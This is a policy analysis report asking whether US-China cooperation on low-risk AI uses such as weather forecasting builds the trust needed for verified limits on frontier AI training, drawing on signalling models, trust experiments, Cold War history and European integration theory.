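# Does cooperation on low-risk AI applications build trust for frontier safety agreements?

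## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 officials and scholars in both countries have looked for ways to cooperate on it while competing over it. A recurring proposal is to start with harmless civilian uses, build some trust there, and turn later to the systems that could do great damage. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with joint pilot projects in climate monitoring, disaster management, health early warning and smart farming. Sun thinks nuclear and other strategic matters are too sensitive for much openness soon, because the two governments lack trust and have trouble checking on each other. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial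 Intelligence Dialogue* (2024), translated from Chinese by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, two other Tsinghua researchers likewise saw more room for agreement on crime, terrorism and social problems than on arms control.

For example, two national weather services could jointly train an AI weather model, a program that learns from decades of observations to predict tomorrow's weather from today's. Each would contribute records and computing time, and both would get better storm warnings. If one secretly withheld its best data, the other's forecasts would be slightly less accurate.

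For comparison, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a verified limit on training the most capable AI models would involve. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that weakens the ban, and accept international checks on all these measures. If nobody trusted the monitoring devices, states might have to switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Cheating would matter far more here than in the weather project, because a state that trained a model in secret could pull ahead in a technology with military uses, and Barnett doubts that anyone could afterwards verify that it had deleted every copy.

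So how would sharing forecasts make a government likelier to let the inspectors in?

### The terms

A low-risk AI application is a civilian use of AI, such as weather forecasting, diagnosis or crop advice, that a state can supposedly share without giving a rival much military or strategic advantage. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four dangers of joint safety research. The work may advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw. Sharing a weather model carries little risk by these criteria, although computing facilities built for it could have other uses. But Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can also work fairly safely on ways of checking compliance with AI agreements, so low-risk cooperation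 can be directly relevant to the dangers of frontier AI.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, including those that could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape human control. A frontier safety agreement is a commitment between states that limits, tests or monitors such models. Some of these agreements would demand little. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, calls for an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a more demanding step, a hypothetical path to a treaty that begins with a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. The regime that Barnett describes would demand more still. A government can set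 up a hotline without giving anything up, so evidence that joint science leads to hotlines would not show that it leads to limits on AI models.

Trust is the probability, p, that one state assigns to another keeping an agreement when it could gain by breaking it. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, a state gains B if both sides show restraint and loses L if it keeps its word while its rival cheats. Signing is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when p is above L/(B + L). If the loss is four times the benefit, a government has to be more than 80 per cent sure of its rival. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to shrink the loss to the size of the benefit, it has to be only more than 50 per cent sure. For the weather model, the loss is so small that almost any p is enough, so two governments could run one together for years while trusting each other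 very little.

Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, therefore reduces how much the parties need to trust each other. It can be narrow in scope. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues use as a model, states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice, is a more modest step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities.

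Much of the contact between rivals takes place in track II dialogues, which are talks between experts or former officials who do not formally represent their governments. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* describes one on climate-smart agriculture that brought American and Chinese participants to Bellagio, Italy, for four days in March 2024 and included time for walks.

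Science diplomacy is the use of scientific cooperation to improve relations between states, or of diplomacy to make scientific cooperation possible. In *Seeing Past the Naiveté of Science Diplomacy to Discern Its Benefits*, the historians Olšáková and Robinson (2022) trace the term, which is younger than most of its famous examples, to the US State Department around 2000. A scheme from 2010 divides the field into scientific advice for diplomats, diplomacy that helps scientists work together, and joint science that improves relations. The weather model would be the third kind. Participants in the round table behind the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy* still found the scheme useful in 2023. Weinkle, in *What is science diplomacy*, reports the scholar Flink's complaint that the scheme is self-serving, since people in the field can use it to certify their own relevance. The complaint has some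 force, because much of the testimony that science diplomacy works comes from those who practise it.

### Five routes from one to the other

If the weather model works, it could make the training limit more likely in at least five ways, and people tend to call all of them "building trust".

Each government may learn about the other's intentions. If Chinese forecasters share data that they could have profited from keeping, American officials may raise their estimate of p. This is the only one of the five routes that builds trust in the strict sense, because the others could all work without either government changing its opinion of the other.

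Personal ties and working habits are a separate matter, because they are useful even to a negotiator who expects the other side to lie. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and RAND credits earlier contact between experts for part of the success. The lack of such contact hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan. Former officials make a similar point about trade and politics. According to CSIS, every major issue that Washington and Beijing negotiated effectively in 45 years went through empowered officials who had taken the time to get to know each other. Such officials learn whom to call and what the other side can concede.

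Joint work also leaves behind shared methods and institutions. The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, has run a dialogue with Tsinghua since 2019 that produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. Yaqi Li's prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) calls the glossary the dialogue's most tangible output. Whether a shared method is useful for frontier agreements depends on what it does. An agreed way of scoring forecasts would not help the two sides count chips, but jointly built verification tools would. Bucknall and colleagues expect that both sides would trust such tools more for having built them together, though trust in the tools need not extend to the rival.

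A state with better models could also offer forecasts, medical tools or computing power to another state in exchange for accepting limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists benefit sharing among possible ways to slow a race between nations, but only as a soft commitment, because hard ones are probably infeasible. Such a bargain lasts as long as the benefits continue. Seeking cooperation can also weaken a state's bargaining position. CSIS reports that some American analysts regard seeking cooperation with China as a trap, because they believe Beijing uses Washington's eagerness to extract concessions on other issues.

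Finally, a visible success builds political momentum by giving leaders an occasion to meet and making the next agreement less politically risky at home. Physicists like this argument. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) gives the example of the 70th anniversary of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where visiting heads of state and ministers held bilateral talks that sometimes had nothing to do with physics.

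What a government should fund depends on which of these is at work. If personal ties matter most, the weather project should employ people who will later take part in arms control talks, and few meteorologists will. A project meant to reveal intentions needs real opportunities to cheat.

### Who claims what

The strong claim is that benign cooperation causes safety agreements, which would otherwise come later, be shallower, or not come at all. Vaughan Turekian and Peter Gluckman, former science advisers in the American and New Zealand governments, make a historical version of this claim in *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They write that the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of earth science, "resulted in the Antarctic Treaty", and that a long professional relationship between the US energy secretary,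 Ernest Moniz, and the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Salehi, "paved the way" for agreement between their countries.

Writers on AI are more careful. Sun expects the pilot projects to contribute to a "modest improvement" in relations, far short of allowing inspectors into data centres. Others do think that trust has to come before limits, but they would build it through technical exchanges on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would leave red lines and release restrictions until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. By confidence-building they mean exchanging methods for testing models for cyber and weapons risks. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy also hopes that technical exchanges on safety evaluation will over time rebuild "a minimal level of trust". The strong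 claim about weather and farming thus more or less combines one group's harmless starting point with another group's step from trust to limits.

The weak claim is that cooperation keeps channels open, so that people can negotiate if their governments ever want them to. RAND makes roughly this claim about contact between AI experts, and Li makes it about research networks in China Focus. USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Revisiting 1975's Apollo-Soyuz Mission* applies it to the joint American and Soviet space flight, whose scientific results mattered less than the open channel. The weak claim is easier to defend, partly because a channel that nobody uses still counts as open, but it has been challenged. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Olšáková and Robinson concluded that claims for science as the ultimate backchannel "have been found wanting", with the International Space Station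 as an exception for the time being.

The rival view is that governments should start with the danger itself, because a shared interest in avoiding it is enough. The Center for American Progress argues that "mutual trust is not a prerequisite" for serious talks on slowing frontier development, as long as both sides understand how bad a loss of control would be. On this argument, the Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to care, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten its rule, and it probably worries more about a reckless American laboratory than about its own. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, also thinks that broad trust is unnecessary. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, says the same about joint attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would have the US and Chinese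 governments share their tests for dangerous capabilities directly and leave less sensitive topics to unofficial (track II) talks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* proposes a more gradual version, in which a working group on weapons-related threats would begin with easy information sharing and expand from there.

*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach 2025) compares frontier safety to the Cold War fear of a nuclear launch by mistake. Nobody gains from a mistaken launch, so neither side had a motive to cheat on measures against it. Some AI risks seem similar, but Werbach concedes that other dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks, have military or intelligence value that neither country is likely to give up. With a training limit, each state may want the other to stop while it carries on. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed a pause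 on the ground that the Chinese would not pause. The rival view, which relies on shared interest, is therefore most convincing for hotlines and shared tests. For training limits it has to rely on verification, and Barnett lists states' refusal of international verification as one way the whole scheme could fail. The strong claim would add something to the rival view if benign cooperation made that refusal less likely.

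### Four checks and a common cause

Researchers can't randomly assign pairs of rival states to share weather models, so most of the evidence is historical. This report applies four checks to every case.

1. Did the benign work come first? If treaty talks were already under way when the scientists met, the science did not start them.
2. Did the same people, methods or bodies reappear in the later agreement? A seismologist who moves from a joint survey to a treaty delegation leaves a trail. General goodwill does not.
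3. Do participants or archives credit it? Minutes and cables from the time deserve more weight than anniversary speeches, given how many of the speakers have a programme to defend.
4. What happened where one existed without the other? Joint science without a later agreement counts against the strong claim, and so does an agreement between rivals who had never shared any science.

RAND's comparison of the Soviet Union with China and Pakistan is useful because it checks what happened where earlier contact with American experts was absent. But it covers only three countries, and they differed in many other ways, including the size of their arsenals.

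The most serious difficulty is the common-cause problem, in which better relations between two governments produce both the joint science and the treaty. Apollo-Soyuz is a clear example. The mission began with the political will of Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, as the USC Center on Public Diplomacy notes. At the 1972 Moscow summit, their governments signed both the space agreement behind the mission and the treaty limiting missile defences. The mission flew three years later, so it cannot have caused the treaty, and both were chosen by leaders who already wanted better relations.

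Political decisions also came first in other cases. The historian Melvyn Leffler, in work for CSIS, found that decisions by leaders in Washington and Moscow opened the way for Cold War cooperation in particular fields, and US-China work on HIV in the early 2000s grew out of an existing US policy of engagement. Politics can also reduce cooperation. China Focus recounts that US-China climate cooperation shrank when the first Trump administration withdrew its support. If politics drives cooperation in all fields, joint science and security agreements will tend to coincide even without carryover, meaning an effect of cooperation in one field on cooperation in another. Checking which came first does little to rule this out, because a joint experiment is usually quicker to arrange than a treaty and will often come first when relations improve, whether or not it helps bring about the treaty.

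The most informative cases are projects that continued while political relations were frozen, and thaws between governments whose scientists had hardly met, because in these cases politics and joint work did not move together. If agreements came just as readily in those thaws, the joint work elsewhere was probably a result of better relations. Even if better relations led to both the joint work and the agreements, the joint work may still have contributed to the agreements. Leaders who have already decided that they want a treaty still need people who know how the other side's laboratories run, and without them the negotiations could take months longer or produce a worse text.

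## Can a state learn that a rival is trustworthy from cooperation that costs it little?

If Chinese forecasters share good weather records, American officials learn something about China's intentions only to the extent that a government planning to cheat on a frontier safety agreement would have withheld them. Such a government would probably share them too, because it would want better storm warnings and want to look honest.

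International relations scholars have long argued over whether friendly acts can ever reveal much about a state's intentions. Offensive realists think states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so have to prepare for the worst. The best-known reply, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, sets out when a modest first step is informative and when it isn't.

### Kydd's reassurance model

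Kydd set out a model of trust between states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). The model has two types of state: trustworthy states, which would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and untrustworthy states, which would rather exploit it. Both types suffer equally if the other side exploits them. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the probability that the other is trustworthy, which Kydd calls trust.

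In an opening round, the two states decide simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect, with stakes that are α times those of the main round. Each sees what the other did, revises its estimate of the other's trustworthiness, and chooses again in the main round. Yoder and Haynes (2020) illustrate the model with example payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In the main round, a trustworthy state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other side, 0 if both defect, and −1 if the other side exploits it. An untrustworthy state gets 2 for exploiting the other side and 1 for mutual cooperation, and its other payoffs are the same.

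Suppose a rival is trustworthy with probability t, the opening round has stakes α, trustworthy states cooperate in that round, and nobody cooperates later with a state that defected. An untrustworthy state that defects at once expects 2tα, because it gains 2α only if its rival is trustworthy. If it cooperates first instead, it gains α from a trustworthy rival and then 2 more by betraying that rival in the main round, but it loses α if its rival is untrustworthy and defects at once. Its expected gain is then t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α. Defecting at once is better only if α is greater than 2t. When the opening stakes are lower than that, an untrustworthy state has a reason to cooperate in the opening round and wait until the main round to defect.

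The same kind of calculation limits how much a trustworthy state will risk. If trust is below one half, it cooperates in the opening round only if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t). Cooperation therefore identifies a trustworthy state only when α lies between the two limits. With trust at 0.30, the limits are 0.6 and 1.5, so the opening step has to be worth at least 60 per cent of the final deal. With trust at 0.10, they are 0.20 and 0.25, so the opening step can be smaller, but its size has to fall within a much narrower range.

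Kydd concluded from this that states always have some informative first step available, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", because trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two groups whose members change with each generation, and likewise finds that signals work in a middle range of costs. But the same reasoning counts against starting with something trivial. A shared weather model is worth far less than 60 per cent of a limit on training frontier AI, or even 20 per cent.

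### Weather data and inspectors in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the logic. Of 1,000 possible rivals, 300 are trustworthy, so a state's trust in its rival starts at 0.30. The state gains 1 from a safety deal if the rival keeps it and loses 2 if the rival betrays it, so signing has a positive expected value only if trust is above 2/3.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 rivals are trustworthy. Nearly every government likes weather cooperation, so suppose also that 95 per cent of the trustworthy rivals and 90 per cent of the untrustworthy ones offer it. Offers then come from 285 trustworthy rivals and 630 untrustworthy ones, and a state that receives one should raise its estimate that the rival is trustworthy from 0.30 to 285/915, or about 0.31. Ten independent offers would raise it to about 0.42, and it would take 29 to pass 2/3. Assuming independence is generous,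 because if one ministry approves all ten projects for the same reason, ten offers are hardly more informative than one.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 states are trustworthy, and that 60 per cent of the trustworthy states and 10 per cent of the untrustworthy ones would accept intrusive inspection of their data centres. Of the 250 that accept, 180 are trustworthy, so a rival's acceptance raises the probability that it is trustworthy from 0.30 to 0.72. Acceptance is a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy state would be much less willing to take than a trustworthy one. For a given starting probability, the size of the increase depends only on the ratio between the two percentages. Friendliness, effort and even large sums of money are therefore evidence of trustworthiness only if they deter untrustworthy states more than trustworthy ones.

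A rival's refusal to cooperate can be informative even when an offer to cooperate isn't. In this example, untrustworthy states refuse twice as often as trustworthy ones, so if a rival turned down the weather project, the estimated probability that it is trustworthy would fall from 0.30 to about 0.18. Benign cooperation may therefore be more useful for identifying a very hostile government than a reliable one.

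### Gorbachev's offers

Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War, when American leaders had to decide whether Mikhail Gorbachev wanted cooperation or was preparing to exploit it. He looked at a broad sample of opinion from politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, reports that Kydd found the Soviet proposals of 1985 to stop nuclear testing and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles had little effect on American beliefs, because the Soviet Union gave up and risked little by making them. Opinion changed after the Soviet Union agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles altogether (the American "zero option"), withdrew from Afghanistan, cut its conventional forces unilaterally and tolerated the revolutions in eastern Europe.

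All of these acts concerned weapons, troops or territory. Even the offers of 1985, which most Americans discounted, had more to do with the danger between the two countries than a weather project would. The history fits Kydd's model well, but it is a weak test because the model allows many combinations of beliefs and behaviour, so many other histories would have fitted too.

Walsh objects that a state is not a single actor. The United States readily agreed to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow, but it offered only small amounts of economic aid. President Bush and the Democrats in Congress had seen the same Soviet signals and agreed about political cooperation, but Bush wanted to give much less economic aid than the Democrats did and was able to block more. So a signal can change beliefs without changing policy. American officials might come to trust their Chinese counterparts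 but fail to persuade Congress, whose members have never met the Chinese officials.

### A test with 321 players

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions. The software paired players at random and gave each one the payoffs of a trustworthy or an untrustworthy state. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

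In the main round, trustworthy players earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting their partner, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing if they were exploited. Untrustworthy players earned $1 for exploiting their partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. The opening round multiplied these payoffs by a number between 0.2 and 2. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed whether the partner was trustworthy, with a 50-cent prize for a correct guess, and said how confident they were. Each session repeated the game between 24 and 43 times.

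The stakes of the opening round had the effects Kydd expected. When they were lowest, trustworthy players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was only weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. When they were highest, the share was nearly 85 per cent, and players raised their trust more after seeing a partner cooperate, but fewer trustworthy players took the risk of cooperating. Two trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the main round when the opening stakes had been moderate.

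But reassurance worked much less often than the model predicted. In theory, trustworthy pairs would always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Averaged over all levels of trust, their actual success rate never rose far above 40 per cent at any level of stakes. With high initial trust, it peaked at 54 per cent. With low initial trust, trustworthy pairs failed 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at medium stakes.

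Excessive suspicion explains part of this. Trustworthy players defected in 43 per cent of the opening rounds in which they should have cooperated. With high trust and opening stakes of 0.6, those who cooperated at the start earned 91 cents on average, while those who defected earned 65 cents. Players who defected also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

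These results are more discouraging for benign AI cooperation than the theory is. Even the lowest stakes in the laboratory were a fifth of those in the main round, while the stakes of a weather project are a far smaller fraction of those of a training limit. Washington and Beijing also start with low trust, and even well-chosen signals mostly failed when trust was low.

People may also respond to effort that carries no information. In an experiment in *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), some promises took more work to send than others. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, although their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, the recipients didn't believe these senders were more trustworthy either. A joint programme with years of meetings and ceremonies might have a similar effect, which would be dangerous if it persuaded a government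 to accept weaker verification.

### Does cooperation in one game carry into the next?

People who have cooperated may expect to go on doing so even without working out whether their rival is trustworthy. Experimenters can check for this kind of carryover by randomly assigning the earlier experience.

In *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, Camerer and Knez (2000) first had pairs of students play a game in which nobody gains by cheating. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7. Both earned $1.30 if both chose 7, but a student who chose 7 while the partner chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Nearly all pairs soon settled on 7. The pairs then played a prisoner's dilemma with the same seven numbers. Each student earned $2.10 if both chose 7 and $1.50 if both chose 1, but a student who chose 1 while the partner chose 7 earned $2.70 and left the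 partner with 90 cents.

Of the 24 students who had played the easier game, 17 (71 per cent) chose 7 in the first round of the dilemma. Among students who played only the dilemma, 15 per cent did so the first time and 30 per cent when they started afresh. This is a very large effect by the standards of such experiments, but it faded. In the last of the five rounds, 9 of the 24 chose 7.

The effect also depended on how the options were labelled. When the options in the dilemma ran from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 7, with the same payoffs for the lowest, middle and highest choice, 50 per cent of the students with a cooperative history opened with the most cooperative option. In the comparison group, 29 and then 42 per cent did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. Camerer and Knez suspected that team-building exercises too unlike office life may be of little use for the same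 reason, although they said they would not bet heavily on it. Forecasting storms and counting chips look even less alike than two games with differently numbered options. A rehearsal in which both sides tried out monitoring equipment on computers that neither cared about would resemble the real monitoring more closely.

States are groups, so an experiment with groups is a little closer to their situation. In *Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2019) had two groups play a single dilemma against each other. The cooperation rate was 8 per cent without earlier contact and 42 per cent when members of the two groups had first played a coordination game together. Surveys and chat messages indicated that the successful contact had made people care more about the other group. This is a change in preferences, and it could have happened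 without people coming to see the other group as more reliable.

*Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) models two states and allows for the possibility that cooperation might change what a rival wants. This gives a well-meaning state a reason to start cooperating, and sometimes to continue after an unfriendly response, though two well-meaning states can still end up in conflict. The obvious application is American engagement with China, and the way that relationship turned out is a reason to doubt that harmless cooperation will transform a rival.

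Changes of personnel weaken the carryover of cooperation but don't necessarily end it. In *Cooperation Spillovers in Coordination Games*, people first played a game whose payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one person's low effort did little harm. They then played one that depended on the lowest effort. Good habits carried over even when the groups were newly mixed, though less strongly than when they stayed the same. Bad habits from the harder game did not carry back into the easier one. If officials behaved similarly, a failed attempt at arms control would not have to ruin cooperation on weather.

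None of these games let players prepare for a fight, which is the behaviour a frontier agreement would have to restrain. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), two players earned money over many rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The better-armed player could pay to strike, which almost wiped out the victim's future earnings. Mutually beneficial trade made confrontation less likely, but not necessarily a costly arms race. Players may have had more to lose from a war and still have wanted the means to win one. A shared weather model could similarly give two countries something to protect while both continued to race for better AI.

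### Raising the stakes slowly

The best support for the step-by-step approach seems to come from *One Step at a Time* (registered by Nikolov, 2015), an experiment with 256 subjects at Renmin University in Beijing. In each of 12 periods, group members chose whether to contribute a fixed amount or nothing to a joint project, which paid off only if everyone contributed. For the first six periods, some groups faced high stakes, others stayed at one low level, and the rest moved up in small steps. From the seventh period on, the stakes were equally high for all groups.

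In the final period, 61 per cent of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually succeeded, compared with 17 per cent of those that had started with high stakes and 33 per cent of those whose stakes had stayed low and then jumped. The last result matters most for AI, because moving from crop advice to inspections of data centres is a similar jump. Years of low-stakes success may help rather little without intermediate steps.

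People from the gradual groups also trusted strangers more at first. When they joined new groups, they were 12 percentage points more likely than others to contribute, but they cut back once they saw that their new partners didn't reward it.

Gradual steps have a weaker record when people can profit by letting others do the work, which nobody in the Beijing experiment could do. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how the money was split between the two rounds. A small first round followed by a larger second one gave the best results overall, but cooperation in the larger round was still low. Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, let one player invest in another in small, rising amounts and found mixed results when they compared this with a single investment and with other sequences.

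Going slowly also has drawbacks. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) studied long relationships in which one side did not know whether the other was trustworthy. They found, both in theory and in the laboratory, that gradual strategies sometimes left the two players jointly worse off than a setting where trust was all or nothing. Time is a further problem for a frontier agreement because the systems it would cover change from month to month.

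### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes give a sensible account of what results from students can show about policymakers. If policymakers are more experienced and more rational than undergraduates, they should follow the model more closely, so the finding that moderate stakes work best probably holds for them too. The size of the effects is less certain. Governments might reassure each other more often than the students did, or leaders might share the students' tendency to assume the worst. Kydd himself, in the textbook *International Relations Theory*, calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though perhaps close enough in some contexts.

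The experiments also leave out most of what makes the real problem hard. Players knew the exact odds that a partner was trustworthy, but no US official has such a figure for China. Players also understood the payoffs and saw without error whether their partner had cooperated, whereas a government may never detect a rival's hidden training run. A bad guess cost players less than a dollar. But governments have intelligence agencies, lawyers and decades of records, and they can negotiate over what to reveal. These experiments can therefore show that a mechanism exists and what weakens it, but not how much one more joint weather project would change an official's mind.

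### When harmless work might still be informative

Defenders of low-risk cooperation can reply that it is repeated. Even an untrustworthy state has a reason to behave well in a weather project that it expects to benefit from for thirty years. This is a good reason to expect the weather project to last, but a much weaker reason to expect the state to obey a limit on AI training. The threat of losing shared forecasts will hardly restrain a government that thinks secret training could give it a military lead. To restrain it, the benefits of cooperation would have to be large and easy to withdraw. Functionalism, the theory that cooperation on practical tasks gradually spreads to political matters, relies more on growing ties of this kind than on what any single act reveals about a state.

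Officials may also come to trust each other as people. Greiner argues in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles would not have happened unless Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had come to trust each other after a rough start. Wheeler, Baker and Considine also treat the two leaders' willingness to accept vulnerability as central to the treaty in *Trust or verification?*. But these were heads of government negotiating over the missiles themselves. Meteorologists may like and believe each other without knowing anything about their governments' plans for frontier AI. Personal trust is also easily lost when officials leave their posts. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, members of each group keep only a noisy private memory of signals they saw when young, and a signal becomes part of the group's reputation only if it leaks.

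A government's domestic policies can also be evidence of its intentions toward a rival. Between 1985 and 1987 Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, eased emigration for Soviet Jews and began his reforms, and Western trust in Soviet intentions rose. He could take these steps despite deep mistrust because they left the Soviet Union no more exposed to an American betrayal. They were evidence of his intentions as long as a leader who wanted to exploit the West would have disliked taking them. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a law that imposed strict safety tests on a country's own developers, including those working for the military. Strict rules for medical chatbots alone would be very weak evidence, since a government could enforce them and still train dangerous models in secret.

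Some benign work is politically risky enough to count as a signal. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and concluded that American policymakers believed signals when Soviet leaders risked their own political position, for example by going against the military. Bowen found that the Americans judged Soviet intentions correctly in five cases and wrongly in four, including the 1956 troop cuts and the Austrian State Treaty. A large concession was not enough if the leader making it seemed politically secure at home. By this standard, a president who defended a joint health project against furious critics would be more convincing than one who signed it with no public attention.

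Sharing sensitive data could work in a similar way. Suppose a project to train diagnostic AI required each country to open detailed hospital records to the other, and 70 per cent of trustworthy states would agree but only 35 per cent of untrustworthy ones. One such project would raise trust from the earlier starting point of 0.30 to 0.46, and three independent ones would raise it to 0.77, enough for the safety deal. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. Agreeing to an easier project is usually weaker evidence of trustworthiness, but a project this demanding would no longer be the easy first step that makes benign cooperation attractive.

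To show that a state is trustworthy, cooperation must also require something that a state planning to cheat would especially want to avoid. A leader who puts up with criticism over hospital records shows a wish for better relations, but a government can sincerely want better relations and still intend to break a training limit. Accepting inspections is more informative because a government that trains models in secret has the most to lose from them. Allowing on-site seismic monitoring of nuclear tests was a real example of such a signal.

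## Do states that cooperate in one field go on to cooperate in others?

In the reassurance model, a joint weather project is weak evidence of a rival's intentions, because a government planning to cheat would join it too. Functionalists expected practical cooperation to spread anyway, because people would come to depend on it whatever their governments thought of each other. Their main example is Western Europe after 1950, and later researchers have looked for similar patterns across many pairs of states.

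### Mitrany's agencies and Haas's interest groups

David Mitrany made the classic case in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He distrusted plans for a world federation because he thought governments would never agree on a constitution that took away their sovereignty. He instead proposed separate international agencies for separate needs, such as one to run a continent's railways and another to regulate aviation worldwide. Each agency would have only the powers its task required, and different states could join different agencies.

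Governments would then give up authority in pieces too small to fight over. The public would come to value the agencies' everyday services, which a war would cut off. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, describe this as a belief that a growing system of specialized bodies run by experts could transform world politics. Proposals to begin AI cooperation with weather, health and farming rest on similar reasoning. But a farmer who gets better crop advice may not know that a foreign government helped produce it, and would then have no reason to defend cooperation with that government.

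Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought Mitrany had left out politics. His revised theory, neofunctionalism, came from a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put those two industries under a common authority. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Haas argued that firms, unions, parties and officials would push for more integration when they saw that it served their own interests, even if they didn't believe in a united Europe. They would lobby the new institutions because officials there now made the decisions.

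Haas called this spread "spillover", and *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) describes the forms that later writers distinguished. Functional spillover happens when governments can't fully achieve a goal in one field without acting in another. A common market in coal and steel works badly if transport policy hinders the movement of raw materials, so the six governments came under pressure to coordinate transport too. Abolishing border checks inside the single market created stronger pressure. Once people can travel freely between two countries, each country's visa policy affects who enters the other, so governments that wanted free movement had a reason to agree on visas, asylum and external borders. Niemann and Schmitter add that such pressure leads to cooperation only if decision-makers find it compelling, which is more likely when they care a lot about the original goal.

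Political spillover works through people whose expectations change. The German Social Democrats opposed the coal and steel treaty in the early 1950s but voted for the European Economic Community in 1957. Haas's colleague Leon Lindberg focused more on civil servants. Community committees brought thousands of national officials into regular contact, and he expected them to get used to solving problems together.

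In cultivated spillover, the staff of a common institution help cooperation spread to other fields by proposing deals and building support for them. In 1985 the European Commission under Jacques Delors published a list of nearly 300 measures for completing the single market. The next year the member governments signed the Single European Act, which let them pass many of these measures by majority vote.

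None of these mechanisms seems likely to lead from cooperation on a weather model to a limit on training frontier AI. Forecasters might need common data formats or more satellites, but limits on frontier training would not improve their forecasts. The groups that benefited would mostly lobby for more forecasting. And the United States and China have no common institution with its own staff and powers to propose the next step.

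A jointly run data centre might be an exception. If American and Chinese forecasters shared a large cluster of AI chips, each government would want to know what else the other was using the chips for, so the project would need rules and monitoring. This would be functional spillover in Haas's sense, and the monitoring might be useful for a frontier agreement. But sharing the cluster would also make the project much riskier, and each government would have a good reason to refuse it.

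### Coal and steel were not crop advice

European integration began with coal and steel. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the European Coal and Steel Community, wanted above all to remove the risk of another war between France and Germany. According to Ruggie and colleagues, he chose coal and steel because any future war would need them. People who cite Europe as proof that small practical steps lead to peace often forget that its first step dealt directly with the risk of war. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a common authority over advanced chips.

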